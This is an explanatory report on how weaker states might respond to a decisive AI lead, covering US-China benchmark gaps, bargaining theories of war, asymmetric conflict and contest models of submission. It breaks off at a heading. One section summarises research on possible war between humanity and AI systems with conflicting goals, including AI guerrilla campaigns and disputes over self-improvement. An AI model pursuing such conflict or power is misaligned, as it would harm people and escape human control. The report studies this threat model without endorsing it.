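# How weaker actors respond to a decisive AI lead: conflict, deterrence and submission

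## What is a decisive AI lead, and what choices does it leave the weaker side?

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence large enough for the state holding it to override its rivals. No state has one today, but several American companies and some developers elsewhere are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A growing literature covers how other countries might respond if one developer succeeded well before the rest. They could attack before the lead matured, threaten enough harm to deter the leader from building or using it, or give way without fighting. Historians and political scientists have long studied these responses in the origins of wars, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and the dealings of small states with large ones. No state has yet faced a decisive AI lead, so any claim about how states would respond to one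 rests on theory, analogy or exercises.

In this report, the leader is the state that has such an advantage or is about to gain it, and the weaker side is any actor that would be subject to it. The weaker side may be strong by ordinary standards. In the scenario analysts discuss most, it is a nuclear power with one of the world's largest economies.

### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *decisive strategic advantage*, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative, because a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, so a rival's progress can narrow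 it even if the leader loses nothing.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates. The holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A state would not meet this definition if it could win any war fought this year but its rivals would catch up within five years, or if it could defeat a rival's army but would lose several of its own cities to retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, and they report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to provide one.

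Arguments about AI races often conflate three things that can exist separately. A capability lead is the margin by which one actor's AI systems outperform its rivals'. A military or economic advantage is what the actor has gained by using that lead, such as weapons in service, access to an enemy's networks, or more productive factories. The will to use that advantage against others depends on politics.

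Turning AI capability into military advantage takes time and can fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before use. In the United States, the government also has to buy or commandeer what it wants from the private companies that build the leading models. Rivals may not distinguish between a company's capabilities and its government's. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite.

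Patell and Guest use *trampling* to mean the will to use an advantage against another country's survival. A state could have the ability to do this and never use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts Bostrom's argument that people hold back from exploiting a decisive advantage partly because they dislike risking everything on an even chance of doubling it. He does not expect the same restraint from an artificial system. This offers the weaker side little comfort, since it cannot inspect the leading state's intentions, and that state's next government may not share them.

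### How a small lead could grow, and what could cut it short

A lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems take over the engineering and experiments that produce the next generation of AI systems. Each generation would be better at this work than the last, so it would produce its own successor faster. Rendall and colleagues describe this feedback, which many writers call an intelligence explosion, and note that it could include the design and manufacture of chips as well as software. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

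Some arithmetic shows what that pace would do to a lead. Let the rival follow the leader's path L months behind, and let r be the speed at which both advance, counted in months of progress at today's pace per calendar month. The distance between them is then

D = r × L.

At today's pace, r is 1 and a seven-month lag amounts to seven months of progress. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's pace, r is 10 and the same lag amounts to seventy months of progress at today's pace, or nearly six years. Six years of progress in hacking or missile defence might overwhelm a country that could cope with seven months of it. The leader might also use part of its advantage to hold the rival back, which would lengthen the lag, L.

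Both quantities are open to doubt. Philosophers and forecasters dispute whether the feedback would run as fast as r = 10 requires, and Rendall and colleagues concede that future progress is highly uncertain. A rival can also shorten L by theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file gets the model without doing the research. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite therefore think that espionage would make any advantage fleeting.

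Imitation is slower than theft but easier. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the charge.

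Slow deployment uses up the time in which the leader is ahead, without bringing the rival any closer. If a new missile defence takes five years to build and the rival is seven months behind, then long before the defence is ready, the rival will have AI as good as the system that designed it. The leader avoids this only if AI speeds up building as much as designing.

Governments can also deliberately lengthen a lead. Washington has tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai, one of China's main developers, has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

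### How large the measured gap is

In late November 2026 the best American model was well ahead of the best Chinese one. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Part of that 18-point gap comes from a change in method, because Artificial Analysis had added tests in the preceding weeks on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. The article also cites the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but this is a projection.

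Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. It used data through December 2025 and its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. This gap is distinct from the national one, though many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

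The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, borrows its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Evaluators fit the abilities to the test results, plot the best American and Chinese models by release date, draw a trend line through each set and read off the distance in months. With 35 models and 16 benchmarks, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the same model looked about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes the eight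 months the better figure.

The gap also varies by subject. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber capability, lags of six and four months, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The estimate also depends on how the lag is measured. Developers release models in jumps, so two models rarely have equal scores, and the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing the weaker model with the next one above or below it misstates the lag. The blogger prefers fitted trend lines, which CAISI uses.

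The gap looks very different in percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the American lead in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. In October, a Chinese state newspaper's article, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

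These numbers conflict less than they appear to. CAISI tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97%, so GPT-5.5 could lead by at most three points, which it did by scoring 100%. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. Across all subjects, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's ability scale. Every 200 points on that scale roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times DeepSeek's. A small gap on an easy test can hide a large gap on a hard one, and strategists should put more weight on the hard tests.

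None of these figures measures power. CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models, so it leaves out any that companies run only internally. Benchmark scores do not measure how many chips a country has to run its systems or how well its armed forces have adopted AI. American models have led Epoch's index since 2023, yet the United States has no decisive strategic advantage over China.

### The weaker side's choices on a timeline

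A lead becomes decisive when the leader can use it to impose outcomes that its rivals cannot prevent. Before that point the weaker side has four broad choices, which it can combine. It can try to *catch up*, through its own research or through the theft and imitation described above. It can *sabotage* the leader's project short of open war, for instance by breaking into the data centres where the leader trains its models. It can *attack* those facilities, or the leader itself, with military force. Or it can *negotiate*, offering restraint in return for limits on the project or a share in the results. If the weaker side waits while the leader pulls ahead, it will have to bargain or sabotage from a worse position.

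Once the lead has matured, catching up and striking first are probably no longer options, but the weaker side has four others. It can *deter* the leader from using its advantage by threatening retaliation, if its means of retaliation, above all nuclear weapons, still work. It can *resist* by refusing the leader's demands and fighting or obstructing any attempt to enforce them. It can *align* with the leader, giving up some independence in exchange for protection and access to the technology. Or it can *submit*, accepting whatever terms the leader sets, even if it gets nothing in exchange.

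Several of these words have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

- A *preventive attack* is force used now because the attacker expects the balance of power to worsen later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon.
- A *pre-emptive attack* is force used because the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike. Israel's raid on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.
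- *Deterrence* is the use of a threat to persuade an opponent not to act. During the Cold War the United States threatened nuclear retaliation to keep the Soviet Union from invading Western Europe.
- *Compellence*, a word that the economist Thomas Schelling coined, is the use of a threat to make an opponent do something or give something up. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened worse until the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles.
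- *Submission* is conceding, or making no effort to resist, without a fight. Lithuania's government accepted a Soviet ultimatum in June 1940 and let the Red Army in.

An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, since the attacker would fear what the leader could do in a year or two, not an imminent attack. Deterrence and compellence are harder to distinguish. "Do not start that training run" is a deterrent demand and "shut down the run you have started" is a compellent one, but AI development is continuous, so a threat against it will usually combine the two. Patell and Guest recall Schelling's point that credible deterrence includes credible restraint if the opponent cooperates. Both kinds of threat need this promise of restraint, called *assurance*, because without it the opponent gains nothing by complying.

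### Why beliefs about the lead can matter as much as the lead

The weaker side has to choose based on what it believes, and it has to be right about several things at once. Patell and Guest list three claims that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to trample the adversary if it did. If a government gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put its chance of being trampled at 12.5%. At 90% each, the chance would be about 73%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the perceived danger rises when all three doubts shrink together, even if nothing has changed in the leader's laboratories.

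A government can therefore go to war over an advantage that was never attainable, or fail to respond to a real one. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war for now. They expect the risk to rise sharply if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also stress that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments looking at the same evidence may each expect to win, and one of them may enter a crisis unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems.

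The reception of one Chinese model in 2026 shows how quickly such beliefs change. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Government testers found the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier systems (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By mid-September it had fallen from third to ninth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking, The Korea Times reported. A government that had based its policy on the July headlines would have had reason to reverse it within two months.

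The leader misjudges its lead as well. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that nobody had a clear answer and that the policies on offer implied a larger lead is always better. She attributes this to anxiety that benchmarks do not relieve, because people look past them to China's electricity supply, engineers or official plans and mistake ambitions for achievements. If she is right, the leader will keep trying to widen its lead for fear of losing it, and the weaker side will have to judge why it is doing so.

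The weaker side's choices also depend on how long it expects the lead to last. Patell and Guest note that an adversary might expect to catch up, or to gain an advantage outside AI. Such a government needs to feel safe only until then, rather than indefinitely, as it would if it expected the lead to be permanent.

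## Why would a weaker side fight when it expects to lose?

War destroys things both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms the war ends on. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) took this as the central puzzle about war and used a simple bargaining model to work out when rational governments would fight anyway. In the simplest version, a weaker side facing an overwhelming opponent gives way. It fights only if something prevents a deal, or if the deals on offer are no better than defeat.

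### The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory, and that they can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the leader wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the leader a and the weaker side b, whoever wins. On average, war is then worth

p − a to the leader, and

1 − p − b to the weaker side.

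The leader prefers any share above p − a to war. The weaker side prefers peace as long as the leader's share stays below p + b. The settlements between these two points form the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. There is always such a range if war costs both sides something. With costs of 0.1 each, it looks like this:

| | Even match (p = 0.5) | Large lead (p = 0.95) |
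|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the leader | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Value of war to the weaker side | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Leader's share in settlements both prefer to war | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.85 to 1 |

If each side loses 0.1 of the stake by fighting, neither side in an even match will settle for less than 0.4 of it. When the stronger side's chance of winning, p, is 0.95, the weaker side expects fighting to leave it worse off than handing over the whole stake, so it would concede everything. The same is true whenever p is above 0.9.

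Fearon also considers a leader that can make a demand its rival must either accept or fight. If the leader knows how much harm a war would do to the weaker side, it demands the most that the weaker side would concede to avoid fighting, and the weaker side gives in. A large advantage that both sides recognise and expect to last should therefore produce large concessions rather than war.

### When power and benefits stop matching

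Political scientists have long disputed whether an even balance of power or a lopsided one is safer. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, reports that statistical studies had supported both views. In his model, peace is most stable when the existing distribution of benefits reflects what each side could expect to get by force. Either kind of balance can be dangerous if the benefits do not match it.

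If the leader already holds 0.95 of the stake when p is 0.95, war would be worth only 0.85 to it, so it has no reason to fight, and neither does the weaker side. But if the two sides hold half each and an AI breakthrough raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the leader could expect 0.85 from war, so it will threaten to fight unless the weaker side gives up at least 0.35. The weaker side can still avoid war, but it has to surrender a great deal, possibly within months.

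*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that separates political power, which determines what a state can secure without fighting, from military power, which determines what it could take by force. It finds that a mismatch between the two is a key driver of war. An AI lead might create such a mismatch quickly, since borders, alliances and trade terms would still reflect the earlier balance of power.

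### Three reasons why bargaining can fail

Two governments may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war, because each has *private information* about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides in the even match were certain of victory, each would value war at 0.9, and no division of a stake of 1 could satisfy both. Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon points out that Japan could not use this knowledge in bargaining, because Russia had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining the war plan would have ruined the plan. A government with a secret way into its rival's computer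 networks would face the same problem, since the rival would close the hole once it heard about it.

War can also start when both sides agree on p, the leader's chance of winning, but the leader does not know how much the weaker side is willing to suffer. Suppose p is 0.95 and the leader's losses from fighting would be worth 0.1 of what is in dispute. The leader cannot tell whether the weaker side's losses would be 0.1, in which case it would surrender everything, or only 0.01, in which case it would fight unless it kept at least 0.04. The weaker side would accept a demand for 0.96 in either case. If the leader demands everything, it gets 1 if the weaker side gives in and an expected 0.85 if the weaker side fights. Demanding everything is the better choice if the leader puts the chance of surrender above 73%. If the leader's own losses would be only 0.01, that threshold falls to one in three.

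These numbers are invented, but Fearon proves that when a leader is unsure of its opponent's costs of war and its own are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. An AI advantage that lowered the leader's costs could therefore make it more willing to risk war for the last few percent.

The weaker side cannot prove that it will fight by announcing it, because it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Signals of this kind, such as mobilising troops, often make war more likely.

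Fearon suggests that a small side might fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and gives Finland's war against the Soviet Union and the Chechens' war against Russia as examples. This reputation is useful only if the weaker side survives to face further demands. If the leader's advantage were complete and permanent, there might be no later bargaining in which to use it.

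*Indivisible stakes* are another possible cause of war. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War in 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two candidates could not share. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but seldom convincing, because governments can offer money, make concessions on other issues or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems. Two states could settle an indivisible dispute with a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction, but nothing would stop the loser from fighting anyway.

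In a *commitment problem*, a settlement fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing binds that side to its promise. This can happen even if governments understand each other perfectly. If striking first gives a large enough advantage, each side will be tempted to break any agreement with a surprise attack. If war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, no agreement is safe once a state's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when it attacks than when its opponent does. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves, even in 1914, but he thinks they narrow the range of workable settlements and so make other problems worse. A state whose relative power is declining faces a related problem, since it cannot rely on its rival's promise to stay moderate after growing stronger.

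A weaker side may fight because the concession demanded of it is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the Finns' main reasons was that they feared he would use the islands to press for more. A leader in AI that demanded a rival's advanced chips, access to its data centres or its nuclear warheads would raise the same fear, because the rival would be weaker when the next demand came.

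None of this makes individual wars predictable. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. Governments in the same position may fight or settle, and whether a particular war breaks out is a matter of chance.

### What changes when survival is at stake

The prediction that the weaker side will give up everything depends heavily on setting that side's cost of war, b, at 0.1. The model measures costs relative to the value of winning, so the same physical damage counts for less when more is at stake. If the stake were ten times as valuable to the weaker side and the damage stayed the same, b would fall to 0.01, and war would be worth 0.04 to that side instead of −0.05. It would still have a 95% chance of losing, but it would fight if the leader left it less than 4% of the stake.

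The model also has to specify who bears the damage from war. In Fearon's version, the loser suffers damage as well as losing the stake. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a version in which war destroys a share d of the stake itself, so the damage reduces only what the winner gets. War is then worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to the weaker side. With p at 0.95 and d at 0.2, that is 0.04, and it can never be negative. Fearon's version better describes a border dispute, because a government that concedes the border keeps cities and soldiers it could lose in a war. Goldstein's fits better if the government expects the leader to destroy its country whether or not it resists, because fighting then puts nothing more at risk.

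Even so, the leader could avoid war by offering 4% of the stake, unless a share that small is too little for the weaker side to survive. Suppose the weaker government needs at least 30%, say control of its own army and territory, and considers anything less worthless. The leader can expect war to be worth 85% of the stake, so it will offer at most 15%, and no settlement will satisfy both sides. The weaker side will then fight if its small chance of victory is worth more to it than the costs of war.

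Fearon's proof rules out this case by assuming that governments never prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. He compares political leaders who do to compulsive gamblers and suggests Hitler as a possible example. But a government can reasonably prefer a 5% chance of survival to a settlement it believes it will not survive. The stronger side might offer 30% of what is in dispute to avoid a destructive war, but if it expects to stay superior, the weaker side has to ask what would stop it from taking that share back later.

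Survival can also mean different things to a ruler and to the people he governs. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets aside rulers who gain from war while others suffer for it. A dictator who expected to be killed after surrendering might fight even if most of his people would be safer under the AI leader's terms.

### How often weaker sides have won

Weaker sides have won more often than a comparison of forces would suggest. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured power by multiplying a country's armed forces by its population. He halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and studied wars in which it was still at least five times as powerful. His later book of the same title covers 200 such wars from 1800 to 2003, of which the weaker side won 28.5%. The weaker side's success rate rose in each half-century, from 11.8% in 1800–49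 to 20.5% in 1850–99, 34.9% in 1900–49 and 51.2% in 1950–99.

Arreguín-Toft attributes these results to strategy. A *direct* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an *indirect* one aims to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger. In the 2001 study, the stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, the weaker side won 63%. Arreguín-Toft reasons that the stronger side cannot use its full power against an enemy that avoids open battle, so the war drags on and support for it at home collapses. Wars between opposite approaches lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for wars between similar ones.

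The political scientist Andrew Mack had proposed a different explanation in 1975. He argued that the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so the stronger side's public or rival elites lose patience first. Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899 and the United States did in Vietnam. He adds that Mack's theory does not explain why some lopsided wars end quickly or why weaker sides have been winning more often.

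Arreguín-Toft's own theory does not fully explain the trend either. In his 2001 count, the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22.2% of the lopsided wars after 1950. Even if the weaker side had won all of those wars, they would account for less than half of its 51.2% success rate in his book.

The record probably overstates the weaker side's chances against an AI leader. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. He studied only wars that took place, which leaves out states that saw no chance and gave in. He also based his measure of power on soldiers and population, so it would miss most of what a leader gained from AI. Guerrillas need places to hide and some restraint from their enemy. A leader that could track every fighter, or was willing to kill civilians on a large scale, might not face the long wars that weaker sides have won. Still,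 a government that knew this history would have some reason to hope it could outlast a stronger enemy, and that hope would make it less likely to submit.

### Why AI strength may be hard to judge

The two sides are less likely to settle if their estimates of p differ widely. Goldstein gives seven reasons why people would struggle to estimate their chances in a war against AI systems, and most of them also apply to a war between states that use such systems. Besides the gap between test scores and military power, he notes that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from and that the fighting might take place mostly in computer networks. Developers know little about how a trained system will pursue its goals, and a system that behaved predictably in testing may behave unexpectedly in a new environment. AI systems may also make decisions far faster than people can, and nobody knows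 how much that would help.

This uncertainty becomes dangerous when one government is overconfident or bluffs about systems that its rival cannot inspect. It does not cause war by itself, as Goldstein acknowledges, because two governments could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. A crisis may not correct a government's misjudgment of its rival's strength. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's firmness that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, although they often changed their minds about its resolve.

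### When the two sides are humans and AI systems

Goldstein developed his analysis for a conflict between people and AI systems. He assumes the systems have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what others will do. They might not need a government to fight. Most wars today are civil wars, and he thinks loosely coordinated AI systems could wage something like a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

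He expects bargaining between humans and AI systems to fail because of poor information and rapid shifts in power. Some likely disputes would also resemble Finland's over its islands. If the two sides bargained over whether AI systems may improve themselves, any compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would also shift power a little.

Thomas Schelling argued that once fighting has begun, states keep it limited by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by fighting a total war if it doesn't.

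Shared boundaries help create that expectation, but they work best when both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own. This part of the argument is weaker for two rival states, because both have cities and civilians. Goldstein suggests reducing the danger by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a territory or a role in democratic politics.

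He leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humanity, because bargaining models do not apply to them any more than to a person stepping on an anthill. The same limit applies to a state with an extreme lead. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.95 and its losses from fighting would be 0.1, it gains 0.15 by accepting the weaker side's complete surrender instead of fighting. If those figures are 0.99 and 0.01, it gains only 0.02. As this gain approaches zero, the leader has less reason to accept even a complete surrender.

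## How hard does the weaker side resist, and when does it not resist at all?

The bargaining model treats the leader's chance of winning as given. But that chance depends partly on how much effort each side puts into the fight, and a weaker side with little hope may put in less, or none. Economists study this choice with contest models, which they also apply to lawsuits, lobbying and elections. In these models, two rivals decide how much effort to put into winning a prize, and a *contest success function* turns their efforts into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize. A badly outmatched side always makes some effort under one of the two common functions, but may make none under the other.

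### The ratio form: effort collapses but never stops

The economist Gordon Tullock popularised a function in which the outcome depends on the ratio of the two efforts. Suppose the leader spends x, the weaker side spends y, and each unit of the leader's effort counts a times as much as a unit of its rival's. The leader then wins with probability

p = ax / (ax + y).

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use an equivalent weight to represent superior military technology or favourable geography. The weight could also represent an AI advantage. If better targeting and planning made one of the leader's missiles as effective as nine, *a* would be 9.

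Let both sides value the prize at V and measure their effort in the same units. Each side keeps adding effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what it costs:

aVy / (ax + y)² = 1 for the leader, and

aVx / (ax + y)² = 1 for the weaker side.

These conditions can both hold only if x = y, so the two sides spend the same amount however unequal they are. Putting x = y back into either condition gives

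x = y = aV / (1 + a)².

The weaker side wins with probability 1/(1 + a). After paying for its effort, it expects to be left with V/(1 + a)².

| Leader's advantage, a | Each side's effort | Weaker side's chance of winning | Weaker side's net gain | Leader's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of V | 50% | 25% of V | 25% of V |
| 9 | 9% of V | 10% | 1% of V | 81% of V |
| 99 | 0.99% of V | 1% | 0.01% of V | 98.01% of V |

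As the leader's advantage grows from 1 to 99, both sides' effort falls by a factor of about 25. The leader reduces its effort because it needs little to beat a weak opponent. At an advantage of 99, the weaker side still gains slightly by resisting, but its effort uses up 99% of what it expects to win.

The weaker side always makes some effort in this model. If it made none, the leader could take the whole prize with the smallest effort, so it would make almost none itself. The weaker side could then win a large share with a tiny effort of its own. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, concluded that the ratio form cannot produce one-sided submission or a peace in which neither side makes any effort. He considered this a crucial flaw because both happen in the real world.

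His conclusion holds when each side settles on a definite level of effort, but a weaker side may also choose its effort unpredictably. A more general version of the formula replaces x and y with xᵐ and yᵐ, where m measures *decisiveness*, or how strongly an advantage in effort becomes an advantage in outcome. Doubling one's effort doubles the odds of winning when m is 1 and quadruples them when m is 2. Repeating the calculation above shows that if m is greater than 1 + 1/a, the weaker side does worse by making the effort the formula prescribes than by making none. At a = 9, this happens once m passes 1.11. But if the weaker side were certain to make no effort, the leader would reduce its own, and fighting would become worthwhile again. The weaker side therefore fights in some cases and not in others, without letting the leader know which to expect. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on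 the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) cites earlier proofs that ratio contests can have this type of *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own alone.

A weaker side that cares more about the prize will fight harder. In the ratio form with m = 1, the two sides' efforts are proportional to their stakes. If each unit of the leader's effort counts nine times as much but the weaker side values the prize nine times as highly, the weaker side exerts nine times as much effort and each side wins half the time.

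### The difference form: giving up can be the best choice

Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the gap between the two efforts. The leader wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k, the slope, measures how much a given gap matters. Plotted against the leader's effort, this *logistic* function is an S-shaped curve. It is steepest when the two sides are level, and even there an extra unit of effort adds only k/4 to the chance of winning.

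Let k be 1, the leader's stake 10 and the weaker side's stake 3. An extra unit of effort raises the weaker side's chance by at most a quarter, which is worth at most 0.75 to it but costs 1. It therefore spends nothing, whatever the leader does. The leader knows this and spends until another unit would no longer pay. The curve's slope at any point is p(1 − p), so the leader stops when

10 × p(1 − p) = 1.

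The solution is p ≈ 0.89, which takes an effort of about 2.06 from the leader and gives it an expected gain of about 6.8. The weaker side makes no effort and still has an 11% chance of a prize worth 3, an expected gain of about 0.34.

In this example, submission is an equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its effort. It doesn't require a treaty or promise. Peace is also possible if both stakes are 4 or less. Neither side would then gain by making any effort, and each would have an even chance of getting the prize.

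The weaker side may give up here because it would still keep something. Hirshleifer argues that this is realistic, since even a victor who meets no resistance has to spend resources to find and extract all the spoils. In the ratio form, by contrast, a side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes any.

### How a higher stake turns submission into resistance

A weaker side with a stake above 4 could gain by fighting an opponent that spent little, but the leader's effort may still deter it. If the leader spends 2.06, a small effort barely raises the weaker side's chance of winning, so it has to overtake the leader or give up. With a stake of 4.9, it would expect to net 0.52 by overtaking and 0.55 by doing nothing, so it submits. With a stake of 5, it would expect 0.59 by overtaking and 0.56 by doing nothing, so it would fight a leader that spent 2.06 expecting no resistance.

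Ewerhart worked out what happens next, which Hirshleifer had left open. He proved that the logistic form and similar ones have exactly one equilibrium, which is one of four types: peace, submission, *insurgency* or *war*. In an insurgency, the leader keeps up a steady effort, while the weaker side usually does nothing and occasionally attacks with more force than the leader has ready. By his formulas, if the leader's stake is 10 and the weaker side's is 5.2, the leader always spends about 2.3, and the weaker side attacks 18% of the time, spending about 3.4 when it does. If the weaker side's stake is 6, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably, which Ewerhart classes as war.

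The advantage required for certain submission rises very steeply with what the weaker side has at stake:

| Weaker side's stake (k = 1) | Leader's stake above which the weaker side never resists |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 10 |
| 6 | about 26 |
| 10 | about 900 |

Ewerhart also shows that making a side's effort more effective has the same effect on the equilibrium as raising its stake in the same proportion. If the prize is worth 10 to both sides and the leader's effort counts 99 times as much, the leader fights as though its stake were 990, and the weaker side submits. If the leader's effort counts only nine times as much, the result is war. If the prize is worth 11 to each side instead of 10, the leader's effort must count about 200 times as much, rather than about 90 times, to make submission certain.

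The choice of k is arbitrary and affects the exact figures but not the pattern. A leader with better AI could expect its rival to give in over a minor trade dispute long before it could expect the same over the rival's independence.

Submission may not last, because lower costs have the same effect as higher stakes. If the weaker side, with its stake of 3, finds a way to fight at half the cost, it behaves as though its stake were 6, which against a leader's stake of 10 means war. Ewerhart suggests that the fur trade had such an effect in colonial North America by making firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. Freely downloadable AI models might do the same for a country that could not develop its own.

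More reliable weapons can also lead a weaker side to resist. If luck plays a smaller part in the outcome, k is larger, and extra effort by either side has more effect. Doubling k in the first example is equivalent to raising the stakes from 10 and 3 to 20 and 6. The weaker side will then sometimes fight, because the leader's stake would have to be about 26, not 20, to rule that out.

Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry cause conflict more often than they end it. A large enough advance by one side alone can end a war, and he cites the common claim that the atomic bomb helped end the Second World War. He finds it much harder to think of conflicts that ended peacefully because of an advance in military technology.

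### The paradox of power

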